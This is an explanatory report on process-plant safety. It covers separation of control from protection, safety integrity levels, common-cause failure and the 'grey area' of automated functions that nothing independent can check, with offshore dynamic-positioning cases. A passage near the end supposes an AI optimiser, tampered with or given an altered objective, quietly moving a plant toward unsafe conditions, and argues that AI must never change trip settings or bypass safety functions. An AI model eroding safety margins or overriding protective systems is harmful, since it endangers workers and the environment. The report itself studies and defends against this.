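# Automated functions in process plants that must keep working and cannot be independently checked

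## How process plants separate control from protection

Process plants, such as oil and gas platforms, refineries and chemical works, store, move or transform fluids in bulk. Many of these fluids are flammable, toxic or under high pressure, so a fault that would be minor in another kind of factory can cause a fire or an explosion. Automatic control systems run these plants from second to second. Engineers have long assumed that these systems will occasionally fail, so they install separate equipment solely to keep a failure from becoming an accident.

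Separating control from protection depends on something outside the control system being able to detect that the plant is in trouble. As companies automate more, some control functions become essential to safety while nothing independent of them can reliably detect when they have gone wrong. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) called this a "grey area" and warned that AI can make it worse. Their report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, which the assurance company DNV produced for the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, also lists four strategies for managing the risk from software. A single pressure vessel is enough to explain the ordinary arrangement that all of this presupposes.

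### A pressure vessel and its layers

A steel vessel on an offshore platform receives a mixture of gas and liquid. The liquid drains from the bottom, and the gas leaves through a valve at the top. If more gas enters than leaves, the pressure rises, and the vessel can burst if the pressure goes far enough above its design limit.

A control loop normally prevents this. A transmitter measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the desired value and opens or closes the gas outlet valve to correct the difference. Holding the pressure this way is a control function, an automatic function that runs a process in normal operation.

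The loop is backed up by an alarm, which sounds in the control room when the pressure passes a first threshold so that an operator can respond, for instance by cutting the inflow. At a higher threshold, an automatic shutdown closes a valve on the inlet. Engineers call the two thresholds "high" and "high-high" (Lundteigen, 2026, *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology). The last safeguard is a relief valve, a mechanical device with no computer in it. The pressure itself forces the valve open, and the gas goes to a flare, where it burns off.

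The shutdown and the relief valve perform safety functions. A safety function is meant to bring the process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises, and it does nothing visible in normal operation. A barrier is a broader category that covers any measure that prevents an accident or limits its consequences. Markussen and colleagues divide the elements of a barrier into technical ones (the shutdown valve), operational ones (the operator's response to the alarm) and organisational ones (the trained person assigned to act).

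### Unsafe states and safe states

An unsafe state is a condition of the process that will lead to harm unless something intervenes. For example, a vessel enters an unsafe state when its outlet valve jams shut while gas is still flowing in. Nothing has broken yet and nobody has been hurt, but there may be only minutes or seconds left to intervene.

A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without causing harm. Reaching one is simple for the vessel, where operation stops once the inlet is closed and the gas is let out to the flare. But the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) noted in the first edition of IEC 61511, its standard for safety systems in the process industry, that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the process. Lundteigen gives the examples of an aircraft, which has to keep flying until it reaches an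 airport, a nuclear plant, which has to keep its cooling water moving, and some chemical plants, which have to complete a reaction because stopping halfway could let it run away. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly notes that when a reaction gives off heat, losing the stirring or cooling can itself start a runaway.

Where stopping is safe, designers can build a shutdown valve so that air or hydraulic pressure holds it open against a spring. If the supply fails, the spring closes the valve and the plant stops. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It occasionally stops the plant needlessly, which oil and gas companies accept. The design does not work for a function that has to keep acting, because a spring cannot hold a ship in position or finish a chemical reaction.

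### Independence and common-cause failure

Suppose the transmitter in the control loop sticks at a normal reading. The controller does not adjust the outlet valve, and the pressure drifts upward uncorrected. If the alarm uses the same transmitter, it does not sound, and the operator's screen shows a normal pressure. The fault has then disabled two of the layers behind the control loop, the alarm and the operator, even though the alarm circuit works and the operator is alert.

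The shutdown still works if it has its own transmitter. This is independent detection, which means recognising an unsafe state without relying on the sensors, software or hardware of the function that may have caused it. Lundteigen holds that independent safety systems must each have not only their own sensors but also their own logic (the computer or circuit that decides) and final elements (the valves and switches that act on the plant). In practice, two shutdown systems on the same platform sometimes share a large valve, each with its own small pilot valve to trip it, and she describes such systems as only partly independent.

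A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or condition disables two or more supposedly separate protections at once. Some common causes, such as a shared power supply or one cable tray carrying both sets of wires, are easy to see on a drawing, but others are not. For example, IEC asks designers to consider whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the shutdown system's sensors, even though the two devices share no components and the relief valve is purely mechanical.

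Duplicating a controller gives little protection, because two identical controllers running identical software will tend to make the same mistake on the same input. HSE warns that redundant control processors of the same type that monitor each other are extremely vulnerable to this kind of failure. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using different technologies to perform the same task. A classic example is a relief valve backing up an electronic shutdown system.

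### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw threats, barriers and consequences as a bow tie. The knot is the event or condition they want to avoid. Lines connect it to the threats that could cause it on the left and to its possible consequences on the right, and barriers sit across these lines. Barriers on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right stop it from getting worse. Lundteigen and Rausand call these proactive and reactive barriers in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides.

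Authors differ on what belongs in the knot of a bowtie diagram. A plant engineer might put a burst vessel there, which places the shutdown on the left, among the preventive measures. Markussen and colleagues put the unsafe state there. In their version, the left wing for the vessel holds threats such as a jammed valve, a faulty transmitter or a programming error, and the testing and data checks that catch some of them early. The operator, the shutdown and the relief valve move to the right wing, followed by firefighting and rules that keep people out of the area.

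Their placement is more useful for automated functions because it exposes a condition that every active barrier on the right of the diagram must meet. An operator or a shutdown can help regardless of the cause only if the unsafe state can be detected without the system that produced it, and early enough for the response to work. The diagram shows a gap where a barrier is missing, but a barrier that will never receive its signal looks the same as a working one.

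### Functions needed rarely and functions needed all the time

The shutdown on the vessel may go years without being needed. Each time it is needed is called a demand, and a function that faces no more than one demand a year on average operates in low-demand mode, as a car's airbag does. The relevant measure for such a function is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The reciprocal is the risk reduction factor, the number by which a barrier divides the frequency of an accident. A shutdown that fails once in 100 demands has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100.

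Such failures are mostly hidden. Suppose the inlet shutdown valve seizes on average once in 50 years and the staff test it once a year. A seizure then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time, which is one way to arrive at the figure of one failure in 100 demands. The example also shows why HSE says the probability of failure depends critically on how often people test the system. If the staff tested the valve only every five years, it would fail about once in 20 demands.

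A continuous-mode function must work all the time to keep the process safe. Under the IEC definition, a dangerous failure of such a function makes harm possible without any second failure, unless someone or something acts to prevent it. Train signalling and much machinery control are of this kind. Because the demand on these functions never stops, a chance of failure per demand is meaningless, and the measure used is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Yearly tests help little, since the danger begins as soon as the function fails.

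A high-demand mode lies between the two, for functions that people use more than once a year, such as a machine's emergency stop. The standards also measure its failures per hour, because if demands come often enough, almost any failure of the protection will be followed by a demand before the next test. Lundteigen remarks that engineers sometimes debate the once-a-year dividing line, which the standard-setters may have chosen for convenience.

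IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, sorts both kinds of function into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026) reproduces the bands in *Functional Safety*, a companion text. The third and fifth columns below are conversions based on a year of 8,760 hours.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand and continuous) | About one dangerous failure in |
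|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a numerical target that a function must be calculated to meet. As Lundteigen explains, it also determines how much effort goes into the hardware design, software and working procedures, with stricter rules at each higher level. Part of the reason is that failure rates can be calculated for components that wear out but not for design mistakes, which are present in software from the start. The process industry mostly uses SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions and combines several of them. Railway signalling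 often needs SIL 4 because it has few other safeguards.

The bands in IEC 61508 look settled. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the second edition as current, with a third expected in early 2027.

### Two planning limits

A risk estimate for the vessel has to start with a figure for how often the control loop fails dangerously. The owner may be tempted to pick an optimistic figure because the loop has run for fifteen years without trouble.

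IEC forbids an analyst to assume fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour for a control system not built to a safety integrity level (SIL). That is 0.088 failures a year, or one in about eleven years. Markussen and colleagues round this figure, writing that the analyst must assume a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. HSE uses the same hourly limit and adds that a continuously operating control system counts as safety-related, with all the obligations that follow, if anyone claims a lower failure rate for it.

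The edition of IEC 61511-1 now on sale is more recent than the 2003 wording, dating from 2016 with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). According to podcast notes from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the clause still sets the same limit and is probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. A control loop claimed to fail less often than this limit allows becomes in effect a SIL 1 function. This is because the highest failure rate that SIL 1 permits, as the table shows, is exactly the lowest that may be claimed for an ordinary control system.

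Markussen and colleagues point out that suppliers of ordinary control functions, with no SIL to demonstrate, may largely choose their own processors, operating systems and development methods. This freedom justifies the rule, which can look harsh towards a well-made controller. A long clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the combination of inputs that triggers a hidden fault may not have occurred yet.

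A related rule applies when the problem starts outside the control loop, such as with an upstream surge, and the loop might contain it. IEC then lets an ordinary control system count as a protection layer with a risk reduction factor below 10, and Kenexis reports that the current edition keeps this limit. HSE is stricter and wants control failure treated as part of what starts the accident rather than as a means of reducing risk. Neither approach gives a loop credit for reducing the risk from a problem it caused.

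The other planning limit applies to barriers that a person has to activate. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for these barriers, so the analyst assumes that the operator will fail to act correctly at least once in ten demands.

British guidance supports a factor of 10 as a default but allows companies to claim more. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best achievable where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. If a company claims more than a factor of 10 for an alarm and its operator, together they count as a safety-related system and need SIL 1 or SIL 2. The guidance then calls for an alarm independent of the process control system (unless that system is itself safety-related)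 and a simple, written response that never varies. Evidence on human performance is needed to judge whether real operators reach even the default figure.

### The arithmetic

With these limits, the basic calculation of accident frequency multiplies the frequency of dangerous control failures by the probability that the barrier fails when needed.

The most favourable figure allowed for an ordinary control loop is, rounded, 0.1 dangerous failures a year. If the loop is backed by a shutdown that fails once in 100 demands, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. Without the shutdown, only the alarm and the operator remain, with a risk reduction factor of 10, and the rate is ten times higher, at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one in a hundred years.

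"Accident" here means an overpressure that nothing stops. Whether it kills anyone depends on other conditions, such as whether the gas ignites and who is nearby, and analysts sometimes include factors for these.

Havtil requires companies to set their own acceptance criteria. Lundteigen reports that the offshore industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape ways, no more than once in 10,000 years. A single type of event that could cause such a loss typically faces a limit ten times stricter, or once in 100,000 years. With the shutdown alone, the expected frequency is once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times too high. A relief valve credited with a factor of 10 and an alarm with its operator, credited with another factor of 10, bring the frequency down to the target of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year.

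The figure of 0.1 a year is the best case for the control loop, and the true figure may be much higher. In Lundteigen's example, the outlet valve of a similar vessel closes unexpectedly once a year. A shutdown that reduces the accident frequency by a factor of 100 and a relief valve that reduces it by a factor of 10 then bring it down only to one in a thousand years.

Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, and failures with a common cause are not. Suppose the control loop and the shutdown have separate transmitters but connect to the vessel through the same narrow pipe, and a plug in that pipe causes one in ten of the 0.1 dangerous control failures a year. Those 0.01 failures a year also disable the shutdown, so they all lead to accidents. The shutdown stops 99 in 100 of the other 0.09, which leaves 0.0009 accidents a year. The total is 0.0109 accidents a year instead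 of 0.001. The shutdown's nominal factor of 100 has dropped to about 9, slightly less than the credit for an operator, although every component in it still meets its specification.

By the same arithmetic, if there were no barriers and the control function alone had to meet the target of one accident in 100,000 years, it could fail dangerously no more than about 0.000000001 times an hour. That is the lower limit of the SIL 4 range, and HSE gives the same number as the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim for a high-integrity system in continuous operation. The lowest rate anyone may claim for an ordinary control loop is ten thousand times higher.

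## How automation produces functions that nothing independent can check

The ten-thousandfold gap between an ordinary control loop and a high-integrity function does no harm as long as a working barrier backs up the loop. Markussen and colleagues argue that automation is making this condition less likely to hold for some functions, usually without anyone having decided on it. Their argument concerns software in general, with or without AI.

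### Why software needs something behind it

Mistakes enter software at many points. A designer may misunderstand the physics of the process, a programmer may create a hidden dependency between two parts of the program, and a later modification may have an unexpected side effect. Engineers have no agreed method for calculating how many serious mistakes a program still contains, or how likely the conditions that would trigger them are to occur.

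Testing can reduce the number of mistakes in a control function, but it cannot show that none remain. A function with only 20 on/off inputs has about a million possible input combinations and about a billion billion possible sequences of three combinations. Real control functions also read continuous measurements and feed results back into their own calculations. Markussen and colleagues therefore think it very hard to demonstrate that software is safe enough if no independent barrier can stop a problem from escalating.

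The barrier, however, needs a signal, and the faulty function may not supply one. An alarm sounds only for conditions that someone foresaw and programmed. If the control software meets a situation its designers did not consider, it may continue with the wrong action without raising an alarm. A manual override does not solve this problem if it runs on the same hardware as the faulty function. Markussen and colleagues do not count such an override as an independent barrier, whatever caused the failure.

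Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, a magazine article on the DNV report, requires detection of both the unsafe condition and its cause. The report itself requires only that detection work regardless of the cause, which is easier to meet and is enough for safety. For example, a relief valve opens at its set pressure whether a jammed valve or a programming error produced that pressure.

### Four strategies for software risk

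One strategy is to provide an independent control function that can take over. It suits processes where the crew can stop an individual control function but a total shutdown is not a safe state. Markussen and colleagues give two offshore examples, the systems that hold a drilling rig in position and those that keep it level. Often no automatic system can detect every unwanted condition, so an operator has to notice the problem and switch over. The strategy then works only if the operator can notice and switch in time and, where the replacement must be operated by hand, can control it in all operating conditions.

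A second strategy uses an independent safety function that can override the control function and shut the process down. Engineers can then argue for safety without proving anything about how the control software works, because the process stops at the limit whatever that software does. This requires that the safety function start automatically from its own sensors and that a few measured values be enough to describe the limits of safe operation. The control software should still keep the process well within those limits to avoid needless shutdowns.

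The case is much harder to make if a person has to start the shutdown. Markussen and colleagues then call for a detailed risk analysis of the control function. The analyst has to identify each relevant unwanted condition, work out how a person could observe it without an alarm, and judge whether that person could realistically act in time.

Operational restrictions limit the damage if everything else fails, typically by keeping people out of the danger zone during an operation. This is often the easiest way to protect people, but it does not stop a well from leaking into the sea.

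The remaining strategy is to build the control function itself to high integrity, so that the required risk reduction comes from how the supplier develops the hardware and software. Companies need this strategy where the other measures cannot reduce the risk enough if the function enters its worst possible condition. Aircraft, railway and car manufacturers use it and can spread the high cost over many identical systems. Few people in Norway have experience with it because the country's offshore and maritime suppliers have relied on combinations of the other three strategies.

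### The grey area

Automation can change a function in small steps until none of those three strategies works for it. Suppose an operator runs a process by hand, using measurements on a screen. The operator can roughly check the instruments by knowing how the process should behave. The company then automates the task, so software acts on the measurements and the operator watches. A later upgrade lets the process run closer to its limits, because the controller is steadier than a person.

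Each step may improve everyday performance, and the function remains an ordinary control function throughout. But an operator who no longer practises the task is less able to take over by hand, and the narrower margin leaves less time to try. An automatic shutdown still helps with the conditions its sensors can measure. For any other condition, safety now depends on the controller always working correctly.

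Markussen and colleagues use "grey area" for this situation, in which critical and complex functions must work continuously to maintain a safe state, as they do in aviation, railways and cars. The area is grey because companies do not develop and approve these functions as ones that must keep working. They approve an offshore control function on the assumption that something else will deal with its failures, so its supplier has not had to follow high-integrity rules.

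The supplier cannot easily correct this afterwards, because high-integrity development starts with the risk analysis and specification, and its rules also cover the operating system, drivers and communication protocols. The supplier may have settled all of these before anyone recognises that a function has become critical.

Under the planning limits described earlier, an analyst using Markussen and colleagues' example risk matrix has to place dangerous failures of an ordinary control function in one of the two most frequent categories. A barrier that depends on an operator lowers the estimated frequency by only one category, which may be too little where the consequences are severe.

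### Conditions that produce the problem

Checking a few measurable limits can reveal excess pressure in a vessel, but it misses some unsafe states. For example, a crane can stay within its limits for load, speed and reach while lowering a container towards a person. Markussen and colleagues note that even a knowledgeable operator may miss an abnormal situation that differs little from normal operation, which is dangerous if the process already runs close to an unsafe condition.

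Stopping may also be unsafe. Detecting a fault is then not enough, because another function must be ready to take over, with its own working power, sensors and machinery.

A barrier must also work before harm occurs. A person or system has to notice the problem and choose a response, and the equipment then has to carry it out. If these steps together take longer than the time available, the barrier cannot prevent the harm. Automation can shorten the available time, because a faulty controller can apply the full power of the machinery at once.

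The check may also share sensors, software or hardware with the function, as the alarm did when it relied on the control loop's transmitter. Markussen and colleagues warn that even process measurements are not always independent information.

Finally, operators may come to depend on software that only gives advice. A person who follows bad advice can put a process into an unsafe state, even though the software moves no valves and the control system is working correctly. For example, Markussen and colleagues expect companies to use continuous analysis of equipment data to justify testing less often. As the example of the seized shutdown valve showed, less testing makes a barrier more likely to fail when needed, and nothing in the control loop would reveal the increased risk.

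One of these conditions alone is often manageable. An automatic shutdown works well when there is little time to act, as long as the danger shows in a pressure reading, and an operator can handle a danger that no single sensor shows if it develops over hours. Problems arise when the conditions combine, for instance when only a person could recognise the unsafe state, but not in time.

### The share of unsafe states that a barrier can see

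A simple formula illustrates the effect of incomplete detection. It is original to this report and does not come from Markussen and colleagues or the standards.

accident frequency = f × [(1 − d) + d × p]

Here f is the rate of dangerous control failures, d is the share of the resulting unsafe states that the independent layer can detect, and p is the chance that the layer fails on demand. So 1 − d is the share that the layer cannot detect, all of which become accidents, and d × p is the share that it can detect but fails to stop.

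With f = 0.1 a year, the most favourable rate for an ordinary control loop, d = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the result is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 0.006 accidents a year. The basic calculation, which assumes that the layer detects everything, gives 0.001. Making the layer ten times more reliable, so that p = 0.001, lowers the result only to about 0.005.

| Share of unsafe states seen (d) | Accidents a year if the layer fails once in 100 demands | Accidents a year if it fails once in 1,000 demands |
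|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 95% | 0.0060 | 0.0051 |
| 80% | 0.0208 | 0.0201 |

However reliable the layer is, its risk reduction factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − d), which is 20 if the layer detects 95% of unsafe states (d = 0.95). Raising d from 0.95 to 0.99 improves safety more than making the layer ten times more reliable. The same calculation applies to the plugged pipe in the earlier example, where d = 0.9 because one in ten control failures also kept the shutdown from detecting the unsafe state.

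The formula assumes that nothing else catches the unseen states. An operator might catch some of them, but it would be wrong to divide the whole result by ten for this reason, because the states that automatic sensors miss may also be the hardest for a person to recognise. Engineers can estimate p from component failures and test intervals, but d is difficult to obtain because it depends on a list of everything the control software might do wrong, which they cannot complete.

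### Holding a drilling rig over a well

Dynamic positioning keeps a vessel in place with computer-controlled propellers, called thrusters, instead of anchors. Drilling companies use it mainly in water too deep for mooring. The computer uses a mathematical model to combine position readings from satellite receivers and local instruments, such as acoustic ones, with measurements of wind and motion. It calculates how hard and in which direction each thruster should push. The rig West Mira, for example, has eight thrusters and four engine rooms with two diesel generators each, according to *Investigation of the unintentional disconnection of the LMRP on West Mira* (2020), an accident report by the regulator Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, now called Havtil.

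The International Maritime Organization grades these systems by the faults they can withstand. Olubitan, Loughney and colleagues (2018) explain in *An investigation and statistical analysis into the incidents and failures* that a class 2 vessel must hold its position after any single fault short of losing a whole compartment. A class 3 vessel must also hold its position after losing a compartment, for example when fire or flooding disables an engine room. This redundancy protects well against broken components but less well against a wrong position that several processors all accept.

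The crew of a working rig cannot simply switch the system off. A long pipe called the riser connects the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well. If the rig moves too far, the riser bends and can damage the equipment on the seabed, and oil or gas may escape. *Emergency Disconnect Sequence design recommendations*, a position paper from the oil producers' association IOGP, calls for disconnecting the rig and leaving the well closed when the rig cannot hold its position. Blades called shear rams cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and the riser separates from the valves, which stay on the well.

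*Safety Alert 2 22* (2022), from the drilling contractors' association IADC, describes a rig that lost power to its thrusters after its fire and gas system received a false signal that water mist was being released in the engine spaces. The system shut down all six engines, as designed, and also blocked the automatic sequence for restoring power. The rig drifted to its outer limit, where the driller started the emergency disconnect and secured the well. Stopping the engines was the correct response to the signal, but the thrusters they powered were the only thing holding the rig in place.

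### Drive-off

A vessel that loses power drifts off. In a drive-off, its thrusters push it away, usually because the control system is acting on a wrong position. Olubitan and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work on position loss. A drive-off shows the detection problem more clearly, because the engines, thrusters and computers may all be working as designed.

The International Marine Contractors Association's *DP Event Bulletin 04 23* (2024) describes such a case on a diving vessel in about 25 metres of water. The control system gave equal weight to the vessel's two satellite and two acoustic position references. During a series of moves, both acoustic references began to drift in the opposite direction to the satellite ones, and thruster activity increased. The officer on duty took one satellite reference out of use to recalibrate it. The two faulty acoustic references then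 outweighed the remaining good one, so the thrusters drove the vessel towards the false position. The crew recalibrated all four references over the next 40 minutes, and the vessel ended up 40 metres off position.

Two of the vessel's four references were of the same type and went wrong together, so the four were not independent checks. The human response made matters worse, though it would have been sensible if a single satellite receiver had been bad. When a display shows that two pairs of references disagree, the officer cannot tell from it which pair to trust.

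Ordinary variation can also hide the start of a loss of position. IMCA (2024) describes another vessel that had often moved three to five metres off position in heavy swell, which the master and officers considered acceptable. Out-of-limit warnings then appeared at about two metres and two degrees. Within seconds, the system raised alarms about every position reference, but the officer did not fully understand them. As the vessel began to drift, the officer watched the console and waited for the thrusters to act.

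### How many seconds the crew has

A rig's crew works with limits drawn as circles around the well. Under U.S. Coast Guard guidance, the crew halts operations and prepares to disconnect in the yellow condition, then starts the disconnect in the red condition. Planners place the red circle based on how fast the rig would drift without power, the point by which it must be free of the well, and how long the disconnect takes. If they measured the disconnect time in a surface test, they must add ten seconds.

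The disconnect itself takes much of the available time. It took about 35 seconds on West Mira when someone started it from the rig, and Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Investigation of the incident in well 7132/2-1* (2019) gives about 55 seconds for another rig, West Hercules.

Suppose a drive-off accelerates a rig steadily at 0.02 metres per second squared, and the riser has to be free before the rig is 40 metres from the well. The rig covers that distance in about 63 seconds. If the disconnect takes 35 seconds, the crew has 28 seconds to recognise the danger and start the disconnect, and in that time the rig moves only 8 metres. If the disconnect takes 55 seconds, the crew has 8 seconds, and the rig moves less than a metre in that time.

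The result depends heavily on the assumed figures, and a real rig would not accelerate so evenly. But the example shows why a red circle based on drifting may be too large for a drive-off, if the thrusters move the rig faster than wind and current would. It also shows the risk of waiting for certainty. IMCA's crew exercise *Action required during a drive off from position* has crews discuss how quickly they would recognise a red condition and which alarms would indicate it.

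Some operations need longer to finish safely. *Safe termination of DP operations using battery hybrid DP systems* (2019), a study of battery-powered positioning by DNV GL (now DNV), includes a method for calculating how much time a vessel needs to end its work after a failure.

### Which checks are independent

Crews have several ways to detect or correct a loss of position, some of which share more with the main system than others. West Mira's positioning system continuously calculates whether the worst single failure would push the rig too far and warns the crew if it would. This calculation is useful for planning, but it cannot serve as an independent check on the positioning system because it is part of that system.

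A back-up controller is more separate. Thigpen, Boyer and Stewart (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis (PRA) of a Mobile Offshore Drilling Unit (MODU)*, used NASA methods to model a generic class 3 rig for an oil company. In their model, the back-up is meant to take over if fire or flooding disables the main controller. It has its own processor and operating station but shares the main controller's thrusters, power system and some of its position and motion sensors. The crew can also steer with an independent joystick, although Thigpen and colleagues caution that crews seldom use it and may find it difficult.

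A better measurement is the angle of a flexible joint in the riser. West Mira and West Hercules both had a separate device near the seabed that measured this angle and triggered a disconnect if it grew too large. On West Mira the limit was five degrees, which corresponds to the rig being 28.4 metres from the well. The device does not need the satellite receivers or the positioning software, and a disconnect it triggered would take 14 seconds instead of 35.

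West Mira's device operated in March 2020, when worsening weather pushed the rig off position. The rig was using anchors assisted by thrusters, rather than dynamic positioning alone. The shear ram cut the drill pipe and closed the well, but about 50 cubic metres of oil-based drilling fluid drained into the sea.

In January 2019, the same type of device disconnected the riser on West Hercules, which was using dynamic positioning in calm weather, because someone had installed one of the device's valves incorrectly. The shear ram could not cut the thick sections of drill string passing through the blowout preventer. A cement plug and steel casing had secured the well, so nothing escaped from the reservoir. The regulator noted that the situation could have been harder to handle if the same fault had occurred later, with oil or gas present.

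A drilling rig with such a device is only partly in the grey area, because its most dangerous unsafe state can be detected from the angle of the riser, and disconnecting leads to a safe state if the shear ram works. A diving vessel has no riser to measure, and a diver cannot disconnect from it and leave in seconds.

### What the incident reports show

Olubitan and colleagues analysed 1,163 position-keeping incidents that companies reported to IMCA between 2000 and 2016. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) adds 227 reports for 2025, up to mid-December. The table compares the main causes. The 2025 percentages are based on the 222 reports included in the cause counts. They combine "sensors" with "position references" to match the older grouping.

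| Main cause | 2000–2016 | 2025 to mid-December |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters and propulsion | 21% | 27% |
| Position references and sensors | 21% | 18% |
| Power | 14% | 20% |
| Computer | 17% | 15% |
| Human | 13% | 5% |
| Electrical | 6% | 7% |
| Environment | 7% | 4% |
| Other | 2% | 5% |

About a third of the reports in each period fall under computers, position references or sensors, categories in which a vessel can have plenty of power and still act on bad information. The true share is probably higher, because classifying reports by main cause can hide how an event began. Olubitan and colleagues found that about a third of thruster failures between 2012 and 2016 started in the control system, a category that includes software errors and wrong operator input. Most of the thruster failures resulted only in lost time.

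IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025) classifies an event as an "incident" if it caused a loss of positioning capability, an "undesired event" if it reduced redundancy or compromised that capability, and an "observation" if it did neither. The 2025 reports included 67 incidents, 119 undesired events and 40 observations, so fewer than a third involved a loss of capability.

These numbers are not an accident rate. Reporting is voluntary and uneven. Olubitan and colleagues counted 110 reports for 2000, 34 for 2004 and 102 for 2008. The record 217 reports for 2024 came from only 56 companies, according to IMCA's *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2025), and a company that encourages reporting will look worse than one that does not. The counts also omit the hours vessels spent holding position, which are needed to calculate f in the formula.

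Norwegian figures cover fewer but more serious events. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Causal relationships and measures associated with structural and maritime incidents* (2014) counts 75 maritime incidents with major-accident potential from 2000 to 2013, including losses of stability and buoyancy as well as position. The authority's *Loss of position* lists two positioning incidents for 2021, which the authority considered too few to support firm conclusions about causes.

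A risk model can supply a rate, but the rate depends on assumptions. Thigpen and colleagues estimated that a generic rig would lose position and start an emergency disconnect fewer than five times in every 100 wells in the Gulf of Mexico. Human error was the largest contributor, mainly failure to prepare the rig and turn it the right way before extreme weather. Generators and thrusters contributed less than a tenth of the risk, because the rig could lose some of them in normal weather and stay in place.

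This seems to conflict with the 5% of reports in 2025 that listed human error as the main cause. But people appeared much more often, in 35 of 190 cases, among the secondary causes, which IMCA describes as the trigger behind an event. The model also counts only events that end in a disconnect, which a person had a chance to prevent but did not. Its fault trees consist of hardware failures and human errors, and much of its data is generic and somewhat dated. The model therefore gives little guidance on how often a software mistake might drive a rig off its well.

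### Ballasting, cranes and managed pressure drilling

Ballasting systems pump water between tanks to keep a floating rig level and stable. If faulty software pumps water to the wrong side, stopping the pumps keeps the tilt from growing, but the crew still needs another way to move the water back. Tilt is easy to measure independently, but it is harder to keep enough working pumps, valves and power independent of the faulty function.

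Cranes have the opposite problem. An operator can often stop one, though a load hanging above a moving deck may still swing. However, simple limits can rarely cover every dangerous movement, so safety depends largely on keeping people out of the lifting area. That protection is lost when someone has to guide or release the load.

In managed pressure drilling, the crew seals the top of the well and controls the pressure inside it by adjusting a valve through which the drilling fluid returns. Too little pressure lets oil, gas or water in from the rock, and too much can fracture the rock. The safe range can be narrow, and the control system often has to calculate the pressure at the bottom of the well because it has no continuous measurement there. An error in that calculation can make the controller hold the wrong pressure while the screen shows the intended one. Holding the valve in one position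 does not guarantee a safe pressure, because the flow through it may change. The crew can still close the blowout preventer if they notice the problem early enough from something other than the calculation, such as more fluid coming out of the well than going in.

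## The case for an independent automatic safety layer

When a control function cannot be independently checked, one option is to rely on separate protective equipment that measures the process independently and acts automatically, rather than trying to establish whether the control function is trustworthy. The case for this equipment does not depend on understanding the control software, so it remains as strong when that software becomes harder to understand.

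### The process responds to its physical state

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that a process's response to a disturbance depends on whether its physical and chemical state is still within the limits for stable operation, not on what caused the disturbance. A runaway reaction may start with an operator's mistake, a software defect, a hacked optimiser or a bad decision by an AI, and it can escalate in the same way in every case. A device that cuts the feed when the reactor gets too hot therefore works without information about the cause.

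This gives the safety engineer a much shorter list of dangers to guard against. Nobody can list everything a complex program might do wrong, but a reactor can become dangerous in only a limited number of ways, and many of them can be detected by measuring temperature, pressure or level.

The argument also covers sabotage. Koelemij describes an AI system that an attacker has fed false data or given an altered objective. The system may seem to run normally while it moves the process in small, plausible steps towards conditions with less safety margin. Testing the AI before installation does not protect against this because the tampering happens later. A separate shutdown system still works, provided the attacker has not compromised it too.

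Koelemij argues that the risk from an AI system depends on what it is allowed to change, not on how capable it is. He accepts that AI can optimise, advise, coordinate and even support control, if its authority is limited and people can override it. But he says it should never both optimise the plant and protect it, so it must have no means of changing trip settings, modifying shutdown logic, or suppressing or bypassing a safety function.

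### What Norwegian rules require

Norwegian regulation starts from the same assumption. Havtil set out the reasoning in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), published when it was still the Petroleum Safety Authority. The document separates "safe and robust solutions", which prevent problems, from barriers, which deal with problems that occur anyway. A more reliable controller is welcome, but it belongs among the robust solutions and is not a barrier.

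Havtil's regulation *§ 5 Barriers* requires a company that needs more than one barrier to make them sufficiently independent that a single fault or incident should not impair several important ones. Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system* requires offshore process facilities to have a safety system that works independently of other systems and goes to a safe condition if a fault stops it from functioning. This system must also provide two independent levels of protection, such as the shutdown and the relief valve on the pressure vessel described earlier. It may exchange signals with other systems only if their failures cannot harm it. Under the accompanying guidance, nobody should be able to override the system's software interlocks, which block or force an action under given conditions.

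Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system* for onshore plants uses similar wording. The emergency shutdown, which handles accidents across a whole facility, must also be independent, and Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* calls for a simple and clear command structure.

Havtil last changed the two process safety rules in 2011. They already cover a neural network that runs a separator, because they don't specify how the controller works.

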